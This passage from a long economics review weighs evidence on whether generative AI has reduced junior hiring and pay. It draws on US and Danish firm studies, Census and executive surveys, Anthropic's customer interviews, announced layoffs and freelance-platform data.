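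By this test, 10,433 of about 281,000 firms (3.7%) are adopters, and they account for 16% of employment. The job descriptions employees write on LinkedIn support the classification. Between early 2021 and late 2024, the share that mention generative AI rose by about 3.5 percentage points at adopters and 0.7 points at other firms. The search terms are imprecise, though, since they already matched 2.9% of descriptions at adopters in early 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT.

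The employment data come from the LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million US workers. Revelio Labs estimates the seniority of each job on a seven-level scale, using the job title and the worker's age and work history. Hosseini and Lichtinger treat the lowest two levels as junior.

From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at firms that became AI adopters and at other firms. Junior employment at adopters began to fall behind in the first quarter of 2023, and six quarters later it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters than at other firms for years, and continued to do so. A triple difference that compares juniors with seniors at the same firm and removes trends in each industry also gives a gap of about 9%.

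Most of the decline came from lower hiring. Relative to other firms, adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter after the start of 2023 and had 1.1 fewer juniors leave. The fall in hiring is roughly 27% for adopters, which hire about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors. Hosseini and Lichtinger report a fall of about 80% because they divide by the average number of junior hires at all firms, which is 5.06, and adopters are much larger than the average firm.

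The smaller percentage also fits the 9% decline better. A net loss of 2.9 juniors a quarter adds up to about 17 over six quarters, or about 8% of the roughly 225 juniors at an average adopter.

### How adopters differed beforehand

Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and the ones that do were different to begin with.

| | Adopters | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 546 | 108 |
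| Juniors as a share of staff | 41% | 55% |
| Juniors who work in highly exposed occupations | 47% | 22% |
| Firms in the information sector | 24% | 6% |
| Firms with headquarters in California | 20% | 14% |

These differences alone could produce about half of the 9% gap. Suppose that, at every firm and for reasons unrelated to AI, junior jobs in exposed occupations fell by 19% relative to other junior jobs, as in the ADP records. The share of juniors in such occupations is about 25 percentage points higher at adopters, so adopters would lose nearly 5% of their juniors relative to other firms (0.25 × 19%).

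Hosseini and Lichtinger compare highly exposed junior jobs with less exposed ones, at adopters and at other firms. By this comparison, employment in adopters' highly exposed junior jobs fell by about 7 log points from late 2022 to early 2025, reversing half of a gain of about 14 points between 2018 and late 2022. They reject a boom and bust as the explanation because total junior employment at adopters did not jump beforehand, although employment in exposed junior jobs did.

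Their best counterargument is that senior jobs exposed to AI had a similar boom and kept growing. This suggests a cause that affects only juniors, which could be AI or remote work.

The timing is also puzzling because the gap for the whole group opened in early 2023, when few of the firms had advertised for an integrator. Before 2023 only about 30 firms a month posted their first such ad, so about 500 of the 10,433 adopters had done so by the end of 2022. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers expected AI to take over junior work and cut back on hiring in advance.

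Another of their tests doesn't fit this explanation well. They lined firms up by the date of their first integrator ad and found that junior employment was flat, relative to other firms, for two years before it. Employment began to fall about two quarters after the ad and was 8% lower after eight quarters, as one would expect if adoption itself reduced junior hiring. If firms had cut hiring in anticipation, the decline should have begun before the ad.

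In a sample of 1,000 firms, tasks that AI can do became rarer in AI adopters' ads for junior jobs after ChatGPT's release, relative to other firms' ads. This estimate is only marginally significant, and there was no such relative decline in adopters' ads for senior jobs.

### Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links Danish workers' survey answers about AI to official monthly records of their earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024. The researchers worked with the national statistics office to survey people in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers, office clerks, journalists and teachers. They invited 115,000 people in late 2023 and again in late 2024. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the second survey.

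Only about a fifth of those invited took part, so people interested in AI could be overrepresented. Humlum and Vestergaard tested for this by randomly varying the reward for taking part, and found similar results among people who were less willing to answer.

About 43% of employers encouraged the use of chatbots, 21% allowed it and 6% banned it. Encouragement went with much higher use.

| Employer's approach | Have used a chatbot at work | Use one daily |
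|---|---|---|
| No encouragement, company chatbot or training | 41% | 7% |
| Encouragement only | 76% | 18% |
| Encouragement, company chatbot and training | 93% | 28% |

In workplaces with all three measures, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. The average saving was much smaller, 3% in an earlier version of the study. Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks. About 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots where the employer promoted them, and about 8% where it did not. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work, mostly dealing with students' use of AI.

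Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that chatbots have had zero effect on earnings and hours, and their confidence intervals exclude average effects larger than 2%. For earnings, 2% is about one week's pay a year. The earlier version of the study put the limit at 1%. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned 9% more than non-users without such encouragement, and other users earned 4% more, but the researchers subtract these gaps because they existed before ChatGPT came out.

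The estimate was also close to zero for daily users and for people who reported saving more than an hour a day. The effect was not statistically significant in any of the 11 occupations, though the estimates for single occupations are imprecise. When asked directly, 97.7% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

By December 2024, however, chatbot users had shifted about 4% of a full-time job's hours into a new occupation, relative to non-users. Earnings of users who switched occupations grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish employees. Chatbots may have helped them switch, but people new to a job may also have more reason to use a chatbot.

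Humlum and Vestergaard then compared workplaces where employers encouraged chatbot use with workplaces where they did not. Total hours changed by the same amount in both groups, and the estimates rule out a difference of more than 2%. The share of early-career workers also changed by the same amount, within a margin of a third of a percentage point. These workers hold about 8% of jobs, so the largest decline consistent with the data is about 4% of early-career jobs.

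Early-career employment fell in several exposed Danish occupations, as it did in the United States. The early-career share of jobs fell by about 0.6 points between October 2022 and December 2024. Even if every workplace that encouraged chatbots had the largest loss consistent with the data, adoption would explain only 0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points of this fall, or about a quarter.

Selection is a smaller problem here than in the US data. Firm characteristics such as age, size and productivity explain only 1.3% of the differences in encouragement within an occupation, so similar employers made different choices. Employers could still differ in ways the records don't capture, but earnings and employment in the two groups followed similar trends before ChatGPT.

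### Unmeasured adoption

Chandar points out that it isn't clear what it means for a firm to adopt AI. It could mean that one employee tried it once, or that a tenth of the staff use it daily. Estimates of adoption among US firms therefore range from close to 10%, in a government survey that asks only about AI used to produce goods or services, to about 44%, in an index based on payments for AI subscriptions. Hosseini and Lichtinger count only 3.7% of firms as adopters, far below both estimates, so many of their "non-adopters" must use AI. This probably makes their estimated effect too small.

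Mislabelling also matters in the Danish study. Encouragement raises the share of staff who use chatbots from 41% to 76%. If junior jobs fall in proportion to that share, comparing workplaces that do and don't encourage chatbots captures only about 35% of the full effect, meaning the difference between a workplace where everyone uses them and one where nobody does. A 4% limit on the measured decline then becomes a limit of about 12% on the full effect. The Danish data therefore rule out a large effect of encouraging chatbots, but place a looser limit on the effect of using them.

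Both studies also miss any effect AI has on firms that don't adopt it. For example, if only one of two accounting firms with 100 juniors each adopts AI and it wins clients from the other, it might keep all 100 juniors while its rival cuts back to 90. Comparing the two firms would then suggest that AI creates jobs, although ten have disappeared. If both firms instead stop hiring because their managers expect AI to improve, each might end up with 90 juniors, and the comparison would show no effect despite the loss of 20 jobs.

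Economists call the part that such comparisons leave out the "missing intercept". Humlum and Vestergaard looked for it in several ways. One was to track the 11 occupations' share of all hours and earnings in Denmark, which stayed stable at 20%, so there is no sign of a general decline in exposed work. But this share covers workers of every age, so it would hardly change if employers replaced a few young workers with older ones. Humlum and Vestergaard mention hiring freezes in anticipation of AI as a possible reason for the decline in early-career jobs.

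Chandar suggests an experiment in which an AI company offers subscription discounts to randomly chosen firms, and researchers then track those firms' hiring for months or years. This would solve the problem that firms choose whether to adopt AI. It would still miss effects on competitors, unless the company offered the discount to whole regions or industries.

### Whether the Danish and US results conflict

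| | Hosseini and Lichtinger | Humlum and Vestergaard |
|---|---|---|
| Country | United States | Denmark |
| Data up to | March 2025 | December 2024 |
| Sign of adoption | An ad for a "GenAI integrator" | Workers say their employer encourages chatbots |
| Adopters | 3.7% of firms | 43% of workplaces |
| Junior jobs at adopters, relative to others | About 9% lower | No difference, with a limit of about 4% |

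The difference in periods can't explain the results, because the US gap had already reached 9% by mid-2024. National institutions are also an unlikely explanation, because Danish employers can hire and fire about as easily as US ones. Workers in the two countries use chatbots at similar rates, and young workers in exposed occupations lost ground in both. In Sweden, according to a study that Hosseini and Lichtinger cite, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations fell by about 5.5% relative to less exposed ones at the same employers.

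The results probably differ because the two studies measure different things. Recruiting a specialist to build AI into a firm's work is a bigger step than telling staff that they may use ChatGPT. If firms that recruit such specialists have 16% of employment in Denmark, as they do in the United States, and all of them encourage chatbots, they would make up a little over a third of the encouraging group. If each lost 9% of its juniors, the group's average loss would be about 3%, which is too small for the Danish study to detect, so both results could be correct.

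However, Humlum and Vestergaard also found no decline in early-career jobs at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, provided a company chatbot and offered training. This is the closest Danish equivalent to a serious investment in AI, though it is less than having a specialist team. The US gap may also partly reflect which firms adopt AI, since nearly a quarter of the adopters are in the information sector.

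Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues combine US surveys of firms' AI use with tax records in *Labor, Despite AI*. They find that workers exposed to AI did better on average than other workers, particularly in occupations where firms develop AI in-house. This would be consistent with Hosseini and Lichtinger's results if senior workers gained more than juniors lost, but an average over all workers can't show whether that happened.

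I find the Danish study more convincing on the narrow question of whether letting staff use chatbots had cost young people jobs by the end of 2024, because its adopters and non-adopters were so similar. The US study offers weaker evidence, but about a change that could matter more. Neither covers the period since early 2025, during which companies have begun giving whole tasks to AI agents.

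## What employers report

Payroll files and job ads don't show why a company stopped hiring, so the US Census Bureau, several central banks and Anthropic have started asking managers, who should know. Most managers say AI has not changed how many people they employ, but their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

### Why adoption rates differ

The largest of these surveys is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). The Bureau surveys 1.2 million businesses in groups of 200,000, one group every two weeks, so each business gets the survey once every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). In September 2023 the Bureau began asking whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. At first 3.7% said yes, and by late 2025 about 10% did (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*).

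In November 2025 the Bureau widened the question to AI use in any business function, and the rate jumped to about 18%. A bakery whose owner drafts job ads with a chatbot would have answered no in October and yes in December without changing anything, so the figures from before and after the change can't be treated as one series. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the rate under the new wording rising from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026.

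Other sources give very different rates.

| Source | Who or what it counts | Date | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Businesses that used AI in any function in the past two weeks | September–October 2026 | 24.6% |
| BTOS, weighted by employment | Workers at businesses that used AI | November 2025–January 2026 | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI for their job | May 2026 | 45% |
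| Ramp, a payments company | Businesses that paid for an AI product | September 2026 | More than 50% |
| Executive survey in four countries | Firms that actively use AI | Published in 2026 | 69% |

The first two rows differ mainly because large firms are more likely to use AI. In Willison's chart, which averages six rounds of the survey, 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. In a hypothetical economy, 90 firms have 5 employees each and 10 firms have 100 each. If 9 of the small firms and 5 of the large ones use AI, 14% of firms use it, but those firms employ 545 of the 1,450 workers, or 38%.

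The 32% figure comes from a Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). It is an upper limit on the share of workers who could be using AI at those firms, since not everyone there does. Yet about 41% of US workers said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). Some of them must work for employers that answered no or that the survey doesn't cover, such as government agencies. The person who fills in the form may not know that colleagues use a chatbot, or may not think of it as the company's use of AI.

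The Ramp figure in the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) covers only Ramp's customers. It also counts payments, so it includes a firm with one forgotten subscription but misses a firm whose staff use free chatbots. The definition of use matters as much for workers, because the share who use AI depends on how often they must use it to count. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 53% of US employees in an August 2026 PwC survey used AI at least a few times a year and 32% used it often.

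### What firms that use AI say about staffing

The Census Bureau has twice asked how the use of AI affected a business's total employment over the previous six months.

| Answer | December 2023–February 2024 | November 2025–February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased it | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased it | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

These must be percentages of the firms that use AI, because only about 5% of all firms used it in early 2024, fewer than the 5.4% that reported a change. In the later period 18% of firms used AI, so about 0.4% of all firms (0.18 × 2.0%) said that it had reduced their staff. Tabarrok reports that the answers were similar for small and large firms, and that information was the only sector where fewer than 92% reported no change.

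About 66% of firms that use AI mainly use it to help workers with tasks, according to *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, The Culled Criterion's AI-assisted summary of the revised working paper. This helps explain why so few firms saw a change.

The percentages count firms, not jobs, so a bank that cuts 5,000 people has the same weight as a shop that cuts one. They also concern total employment, which can stay level while a company hires fewer people. Suppose a company with 100 employees loses 10 a year and plans to hire 20 to reach 110. If AI lets it manage with 100, it hires 10, and its manager can truthfully answer "no change" although the company hired half as many people as planned.

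The answers therefore don't contradict the payroll evidence on young workers. In the ADP records, the 19% shortfall among young workers in exposed jobs comes to about 41,000 people, or 0.9% of everyone in the sample. An employer with 100 staff that had one fewer junior because of AI would probably not report that AI had changed its total employment.

### What executives expect

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds use AI regularly themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. About nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

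The same executives expect larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predict that AI will raise their firm's productivity by 1.4% and its output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%, or seven jobs at a firm with 1,000 employees. Employees expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

The executives' three numbers are roughly consistent, since output per worker rises by about 1.5% if output grows by 0.8% and employment falls by 0.7%. In a simple model where labour is the only input, they also imply a price elasticity of demand of about 0.6 (0.8 / 1.4). Executives appear to expect cheaper production to bring in some new sales, but not enough to keep all their staff busy.

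In a Federal Reserve survey of 734 executives (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), respondents on balance expected AI to reduce total employment slightly in the near term. Larger companies expected to cut routine clerical jobs more than smaller ones did, while smaller companies expected to add more technical jobs. Most firms have adopted AI only to a limited extent, mainly through subscriptions, which may be why the expected declines are small.

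S&P Global's worldwide survey also found that small firms were more optimistic than firms overall about how AI investment would affect employment over the next 12 months. The net balance was +3 points among small firms and −2 points among all firms. A net balance is the share of firms that expect an increase minus the share that expect a decrease, so −2 could mean that 10% expect an increase and 12% expect a decrease. It does not measure how much employment will change.

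Firms have become good at predicting whether they will use AI. In late 2025 just over 20% expected to use it within six months, and just over 21% were doing so by the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's account of a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Its effect on staff seems harder to predict. Rike and Buchanan report that 32% of respondents to a McKinsey survey in 2025 expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, and 14% in the 2026 survey said it had. The respondents may not be the same people, but the gap is large enough to justify caution about executives' forecasts of job cuts.

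McKinsey's 14% is seven times the Census figure for firms that cut staff because of AI. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of US businesses and asks about a six-month period, so its figure is the better guide to the typical American firm.

### Interviews with Anthropic's customers

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026), which shares its title with Microsoft's paper on Copilot, is based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviews can show how a company manages with fewer people, which a survey with fixed answers can't. The companies described few layoffs but a lot of reduced hiring.

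In Neely (2026), *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, two thirds of the employers said they were hiring less because of AI, and only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without the extra staff they would once have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. One company installed an AI agent to check documents against its approval rules, then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%, without laying anyone off.

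Nine companies also cut back on outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal services, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese article on the study. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, adds that offshore contractors were particularly affected. The companies don't employ these contractors, so the lost work would not appear in US payroll records or in a company's answer about its total employment.

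The study's weakness is its selection of companies. All 58 are US business customers of Anthropic, and the researchers chose them for variety, from AI start-ups to trucking companies and century-old manufacturers. The researchers say they did not try to build a representative sample. The two-thirds figure therefore describes only these 58 companies and can't serve as an estimate for the whole economy, even with a margin of error.

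Selection probably makes the effect on hiring look larger than it is at other companies. A company that buys Claude for its staff expects to gain from it, and one that tried it and gave up is no longer a customer. People who agree to talk to their AI supplier about AI may also be the ones who championed it. On layoffs the bias could go the other way, because a manager may not want to describe dismissals to a supplier, even anonymously. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, since evidence that its product causes layoffs would be bad publicity. But it published the finding on hiring, which isn't flattering either. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's own recruitment has moved the same way, with a smaller share of junior technical jobs.

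The interviews also suggest why managers' reports can understate what AI does. Huxiu reports that one executive found employees wouldn't say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. Among the uses with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs, while only 7% directly benefited employees. Workers have little reason to tell their managers about a shortcut when the company gets most of the benefit, so managers may not know about all the savings.

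### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

The most quoted figures on AI and job losses come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. Every month it adds up the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and groups them by the reason given. It has counted AI as a separate reason since 2023.

Employers announced 692,510 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 41% fewer than in the same period of 2025 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They attributed 142,393 of these cuts, or 21%, to AI, according to a Chinese financial news report, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026). In all of 2025, they attributed 54,836 cuts to AI, or 5% of the total (longform.social, 2026). The cuts attributed to AI in 2026 equal about 0.09% of the roughly 160 million people working in the United States.

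The monthly figures are erratic. AI accounted for 20,992 cuts in November 2026, 28% of that month's total and more than 16 times as many as in October. The count records cuts when a company announces them, even if they will take years. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. Announced cuts in Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 a year later. If most of those belong to this plan, and Challenger counted them under AI, one company may account for most of the month's AI total.

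Companies also supply the reasons for their layoffs themselves. Brookings warns against research that relies on such statements, because executives are under pressure to show that they are using AI. A chief executive would find it much easier to blame layoffs on AI than to admit to having hired too many people after the pandemic.

Some of the job cuts that technology companies now attribute to AI may be ones they would have made anyway and explained differently a year ago. Cuts attributed to AI across all industries were about 88,000 higher in the first eleven months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, and until November most of the companies citing AI were in technology. But total cuts in technology rose by only about 25,000. It is also possible that these companies' other reasons for cutting staff faded just as AI became a real one, and the totals can't distinguish between the two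 explanations.

Harvard Business Review found that companies were laying people off in anticipation of AI, not because it was already doing their work, according to AI Agent Store's *This Weekly Update* (2026). AI is in one sense a cause of such a layoff, since the job would have survived without the expectation. But the layoff isn't evidence of what AI can do, and the company may have to rehire if the expectation is wrong. Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast say that employers who plan cuts around AI should name the work it changes, Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports. The same test is useful for reading announcements, since "AI will check invoices" can be verified, unlike "we are becoming an AI-first company".

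### Cuts that nobody announces

Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. Layoffs blamed on AI can upset customers and the remaining staff, and a hiring freeze saves much of the same money without layoffs. Neely points out that a freeze needs no announcement or consultation, and that nobody is there to push back. ServiceNow's finance chief told investors in October 2026 that efficiency gains mean "we're able to not hire as many people", but a count of announced job cuts would not include this reduced hiring.

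Managers have less reason to impress investors when they answer anonymously, so private answers offer a check on public ones. Only 2% of AI-using firms told the Census Bureau that AI had reduced their employment, and only two of Anthropic's 58 companies described eliminating someone's job. This makes it more likely that companies overstate AI's role in the layoffs they announce. Public statements may understate the effect on hiring, however, because two thirds of the same 58 companies said they were recruiting fewer people, which companies rarely announce.

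The two errors don't cancel out, because announced layoffs affect people who already have jobs and a hiring freeze mostly affects applicants. ADP's records fit a hiring freeze better than layoffs, since separation rates for young workers in exposed occupations have fallen along with hiring. The Census Bureau could test this on a representative sample by also asking businesses how many people they would have hired without AI. Managers would have to guess, but they already do when the Bureau asks how AI affected their total employment.

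## Pay of employees and freelancers

The evidence on pay is more contradictory than the evidence on hiring. US payroll records show hardly any change in base pay linked to AI, while a July 2026 study from an investment manager estimates a 6.7% pay loss for the workers most exposed to AI.

### Which tasks the machine takes

Whether automation raises or lowers pay in a job depends largely on which tasks it takes over. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) model occupations in which every worker has to do all the tasks that machines don't, so the hardest remaining task determines who can take the job. Automating the easy tasks leaves a job that fewer people qualify for, so pay rises and employment falls relative to other occupations. Automating the hard tasks has the opposite effect.

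Computers changed two groups of US clerks in these opposite ways between 1980 and 2018.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Work that computers took over | Basic bookkeeping | Computing prices, checking stock against rules |
| Work that remained | Solving problems, making decisions | Counting, stocking, weighing |
| Jobs | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | 0.54 million to 1.48 million |
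| Real hourly pay | $13.07 to $18.17 | $14.30 to $12.43 |

Accounting clerks' pay rose by 39% while almost a third of accounting clerk jobs disappeared. Inventory clerks' pay fell by 13% while the number of inventory clerk jobs nearly tripled.

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They judged how much expertise a task needs from the words in its description, treating rare words specific to one subject as a sign of expert work. They acknowledge that accounting clerks' jobs may have disappeared because software made each clerk more productive and firms didn't need more bookkeeping, not because few people qualified.

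### Base pay in the ADP records

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also examined the inflation-adjusted annual base pay of workers in the ADP sample. Pay has followed similar paths at every age and level of exposure to AI, even though young workers' employment in exposed occupations was 19% below its expected level.

Average pay can stay level despite a pay cut if firms also hire fewer juniors. Suppose a firm has five first-year analysts earning $50,000 and five second-years earning $60,000, an average of $55,000. The next year, the five first-years move up to replace the second-years, and the firm hires only two new first-years. The average rises to about $57,100, nearly 4% higher, although the pay scale is the same. If the firm had also cut the scale by 4%, the average would have barely changed.

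The researchers therefore looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, real base pay grew more slowly in more exposed jobs, at all ages. Among new hires, starting pay had no clear relationship with exposure for young workers but rose slightly faster in more exposed jobs for older workers. All these differences are small compared with the gap in employment.

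Average starting pay can mislead in a similar way. If a firm that used to hire 20 graduates now hires only the best ten, the average can stay level even though an equally able graduate gets a lower offer than before.

Base pay also leaves out bonuses, commissions, shares, overtime and tips. If a software developer earns a $150,000 salary and $100,000 in shares and bonuses, a 30% cut in the extras lowers total pay by 12% and leaves base pay unchanged. For hourly staff, overtime matters more. A support agent who works 40 regular hours and five overtime hours at time and a half loses about 16% of weekly earnings if the overtime stops.

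### Pay gaps within exposed occupations

Average pay can also stay level while pay gaps between workers change. Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, used CPS earnings data from 2018 to June 2026 to estimate how much an extra year of schooling or experience adds to pay. They expected chatbots to lower the value of textbook knowledge and raise the value of judgement learned on the job. To test this, they compared the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed quarter, before and after ChatGPT's release.

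Before the release, each year of schooling added about 7.5 log points to pay in the exposed occupations. Afterwards, this gain fell by 0.55 log points relative to the comparison group. For a worker with four more years of schooling than a colleague, that reduces the pay advantage from about 35% to about 32%.

The return to a year of experience rose by 0.26 points for people three years into their careers and fell by 0.12 points for people 25 years in, switching from a rise to a fall at about 18 years. Added up over a career, these changes raised the pay of workers with five years' experience by about 1.3% relative to newcomers, and that of workers with 18 years' experience by about 2.8%. The results changed little when the researchers excluded the technology sector, and a test that dated the break to the start of the pandemic found no effect. Still, another change that affected office work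 in late 2022 could have contributed.

*AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025) found larger losses in data on 138 million US workers. Average pay at firms with more exposed occupations fell by 4.5% relative to other firms. Starting pay at these firms fell by 6.3% for junior jobs and 5.9% for mid-level ones, which conflicts with the ADP result for young hires. Part of the difference may arise because this study compares firms instead of occupations. If exposed firms began hiring for lower-paid occupations, their average starting pay would fall even if pay for each job stayed the same.

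### The Apollo study

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, report lower pay with no detectable effect on employment. They work for Apollo Global Management, an investment manager with a commercial interest in how AI affects companies. They conclude that firms are holding down wages to keep the gains from AI, but they infer this from pay and employment figures rather than from profits.

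They matched 321 occupations to usage scores from the Anthropic Economic Index and followed them from 2015 to 2025. They counted occupations scoring at least 0.5 as highly exposed and used the rest as the comparison group. After 2023, "real wage growth" in the exposed group was 6.7% lower. Their estimate of the total cost implies that this figure describes a lower level of pay rather than a slower growth rate. A loss of $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers is about $4,800 each, or 6.7% of a $72,000 salary.

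The cut-off puts occupations scoring 0.49 in the comparison group and those scoring 0.51 in the exposed group. If AI's effect on pay rises gradually with exposure, the comparison group contains many partly affected jobs, which would make the estimate too small. The exposed group is under 4% of US workers, so a few large occupations could largely determine the result. Which occupations pass the cut-off also depends on who uses Claude.

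A bigger risk is that pay in the two groups was already diverging before 2023. Suppose pay in the exposed group had fallen by one point a year relative to other occupations since 2015. The average year after the break is about five and a half years later than the average year before it, so the method would show a loss of about 5.5 points even if nothing had changed in 2023. A relative decline of 1.2 points a year would produce the whole 6.7%.

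Such a drift is plausible. Henseke and colleagues found that pay in exposed occupations in Britain had begun to fall behind before ChatGPT came out. Pay in low-wage, in-person US jobs also rose unusually fast during the labour shortages after the pandemic, and most of these jobs would be in the comparison group.

The post-pandemic raises could also help explain why Edlich and Slok find the largest wage losses among low earners. They report a 10.7% decline for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, 24.3% for service workers and no significant effect for top earners. The researchers treat the service-worker figure with caution because that subsample is small, according to The Next Web's *Apollo finds AI is hitting paychecks rather than payrolls*.

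### Freelance markets after ChatGPT

Prices on freelance platforms can change faster than salaries because clients buy small projects and can choose someone else for the next one. Early studies focused on the amount of work. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2023), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed 92,547 freelancers on Upwork, a large marketplace for remote work, from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, monthly jobs fell by 2% and earnings by 5.2% for freelancers who offered writing, proofreading and copy-editing, relative to those in less affected fields. A strong record did not protect freelancers from these losses. The data on hours were too patchy to show whether hourly rates had changed.

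Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) found in *Who Is AI Replacing?* that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, clients' job posts for writing and coding work that is easy to automate had fallen by 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive work. This is much larger than the 2% fall that Hui and colleagues found, partly because they counted jobs per freelancer and could include only people who still had a profile in April 2023. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe evidence that web developers, by contrast, completed more tasks and earned more on average after ChatGPT.

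*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) extends the Upwork record to March 2026, with 2.26 million contracts. Contracts per freelancer in translation, the most exposed category, fell by about 7% relative to an unexposed category, and by 9.6% in the final year. The comparison is imperfect because the study's 2023 exposure scores rate graphic design at 0 and software development at 0.05, although AI tools now do a lot of both. The estimate is too small if designers have lost work to AI, and too large if developers have gained work.

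Siddiq and Zhang also built a model that predicts how much work each freelancer gets from their profile, track record and hourly rate. In exposed categories, skills and track record became less useful for predicting demand, and the hourly rate became more useful. In the final year, demand also shifted about 8% more towards cheaper freelancers in the most exposed category than in an unexposed one. The evidence for this shift is weak on its own, because when they randomly shuffled the exposure scores among categories, about 12% of the shuffles produced a shift at least as large.

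If work really is shifting to cheaper freelancers, clients can pay less on average without any freelancer cutting their rate. Suppose one translator charges $50 an hour and another $30, and each works 100 hours, so clients pay $40 an hour on average. If 20 hours move to the cheaper translator, the average falls to $38. Individual rates on Upwork varied by only about $8 around each freelancer's average, while posted rates differed between freelancers by about $46.

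### Freelance work that uses AI

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, November 2026), a study by OpenAI and Upwork, compared job posts in which clients asked for AI skills or tools, or for work on AI output, with all other posts.

| AI-related posts compared with others | Raw gap | Same type of work and month |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed project budget | +70% | +52% |
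| Posted hourly rate | +9% | +1.5% |
| Hours worked in the first 90 days | | +41% |

An hourly contract for AI-related work is therefore worth about 43% more (1.015 × 1.41), almost entirely because it lasts more hours. In 2025 Upwork had reported that freelancers in AI earned over 40% more per hour than others. Upwork's research director said the extra earnings typically went to people who already had experience in their field, according to Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025). The 1.5% figure is a better estimate of what AI skills add to the hourly rate, although both companies benefit if AI appears to create freelance work.

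Other freelancers did worse. Between early 2023 and early 2025, Upwork posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall. Chin and colleagues found that 43 of 63 categories fit a pattern in which work that people use ChatGPT heavily for lost share and other work gained it.

A freelancer's income can also fall while their hourly rate stays the same. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, explains that clients who use the same AI tools base the price on the faster time. A job that took ten hours at $10 an hour used to pay $100. If AI cuts it to four hours and the client knows this, it pays $40. The freelancer still earns $10 an hour but needs two and a half times as many jobs to earn the same income.

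### Why pay has moved less than hiring

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest two reasons for the flat base pay. Employers may be slow to change pay, or gains in some jobs may offset losses in others.

Slow adjustment is probably only part of the explanation. Employers rarely cut salaries, but real pay falls when raises don't keep up with inflation. With prices rising by 3% a year, a pay freeze from November 2022 to June 2026 would have cut real pay by about 10%. The slower pay growth for people who stayed in exposed jobs may be a mild version of this. But employers can lower starting pay without cutting anyone's salary, and ADP's records show no clear decline in young workers' starting pay.

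AI may also be so cheap that workers can't keep their jobs by accepting lower pay. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) estimates that the firms most exposed to AI replaced each dollar of labour with about three cents of AI spending. At that ratio, a freelancer who charges $100 would have to accept about $3 to compete on price. Most would lose the job instead. Hiring would then fall, but pay would change little because AI can't do the remaining work as well.

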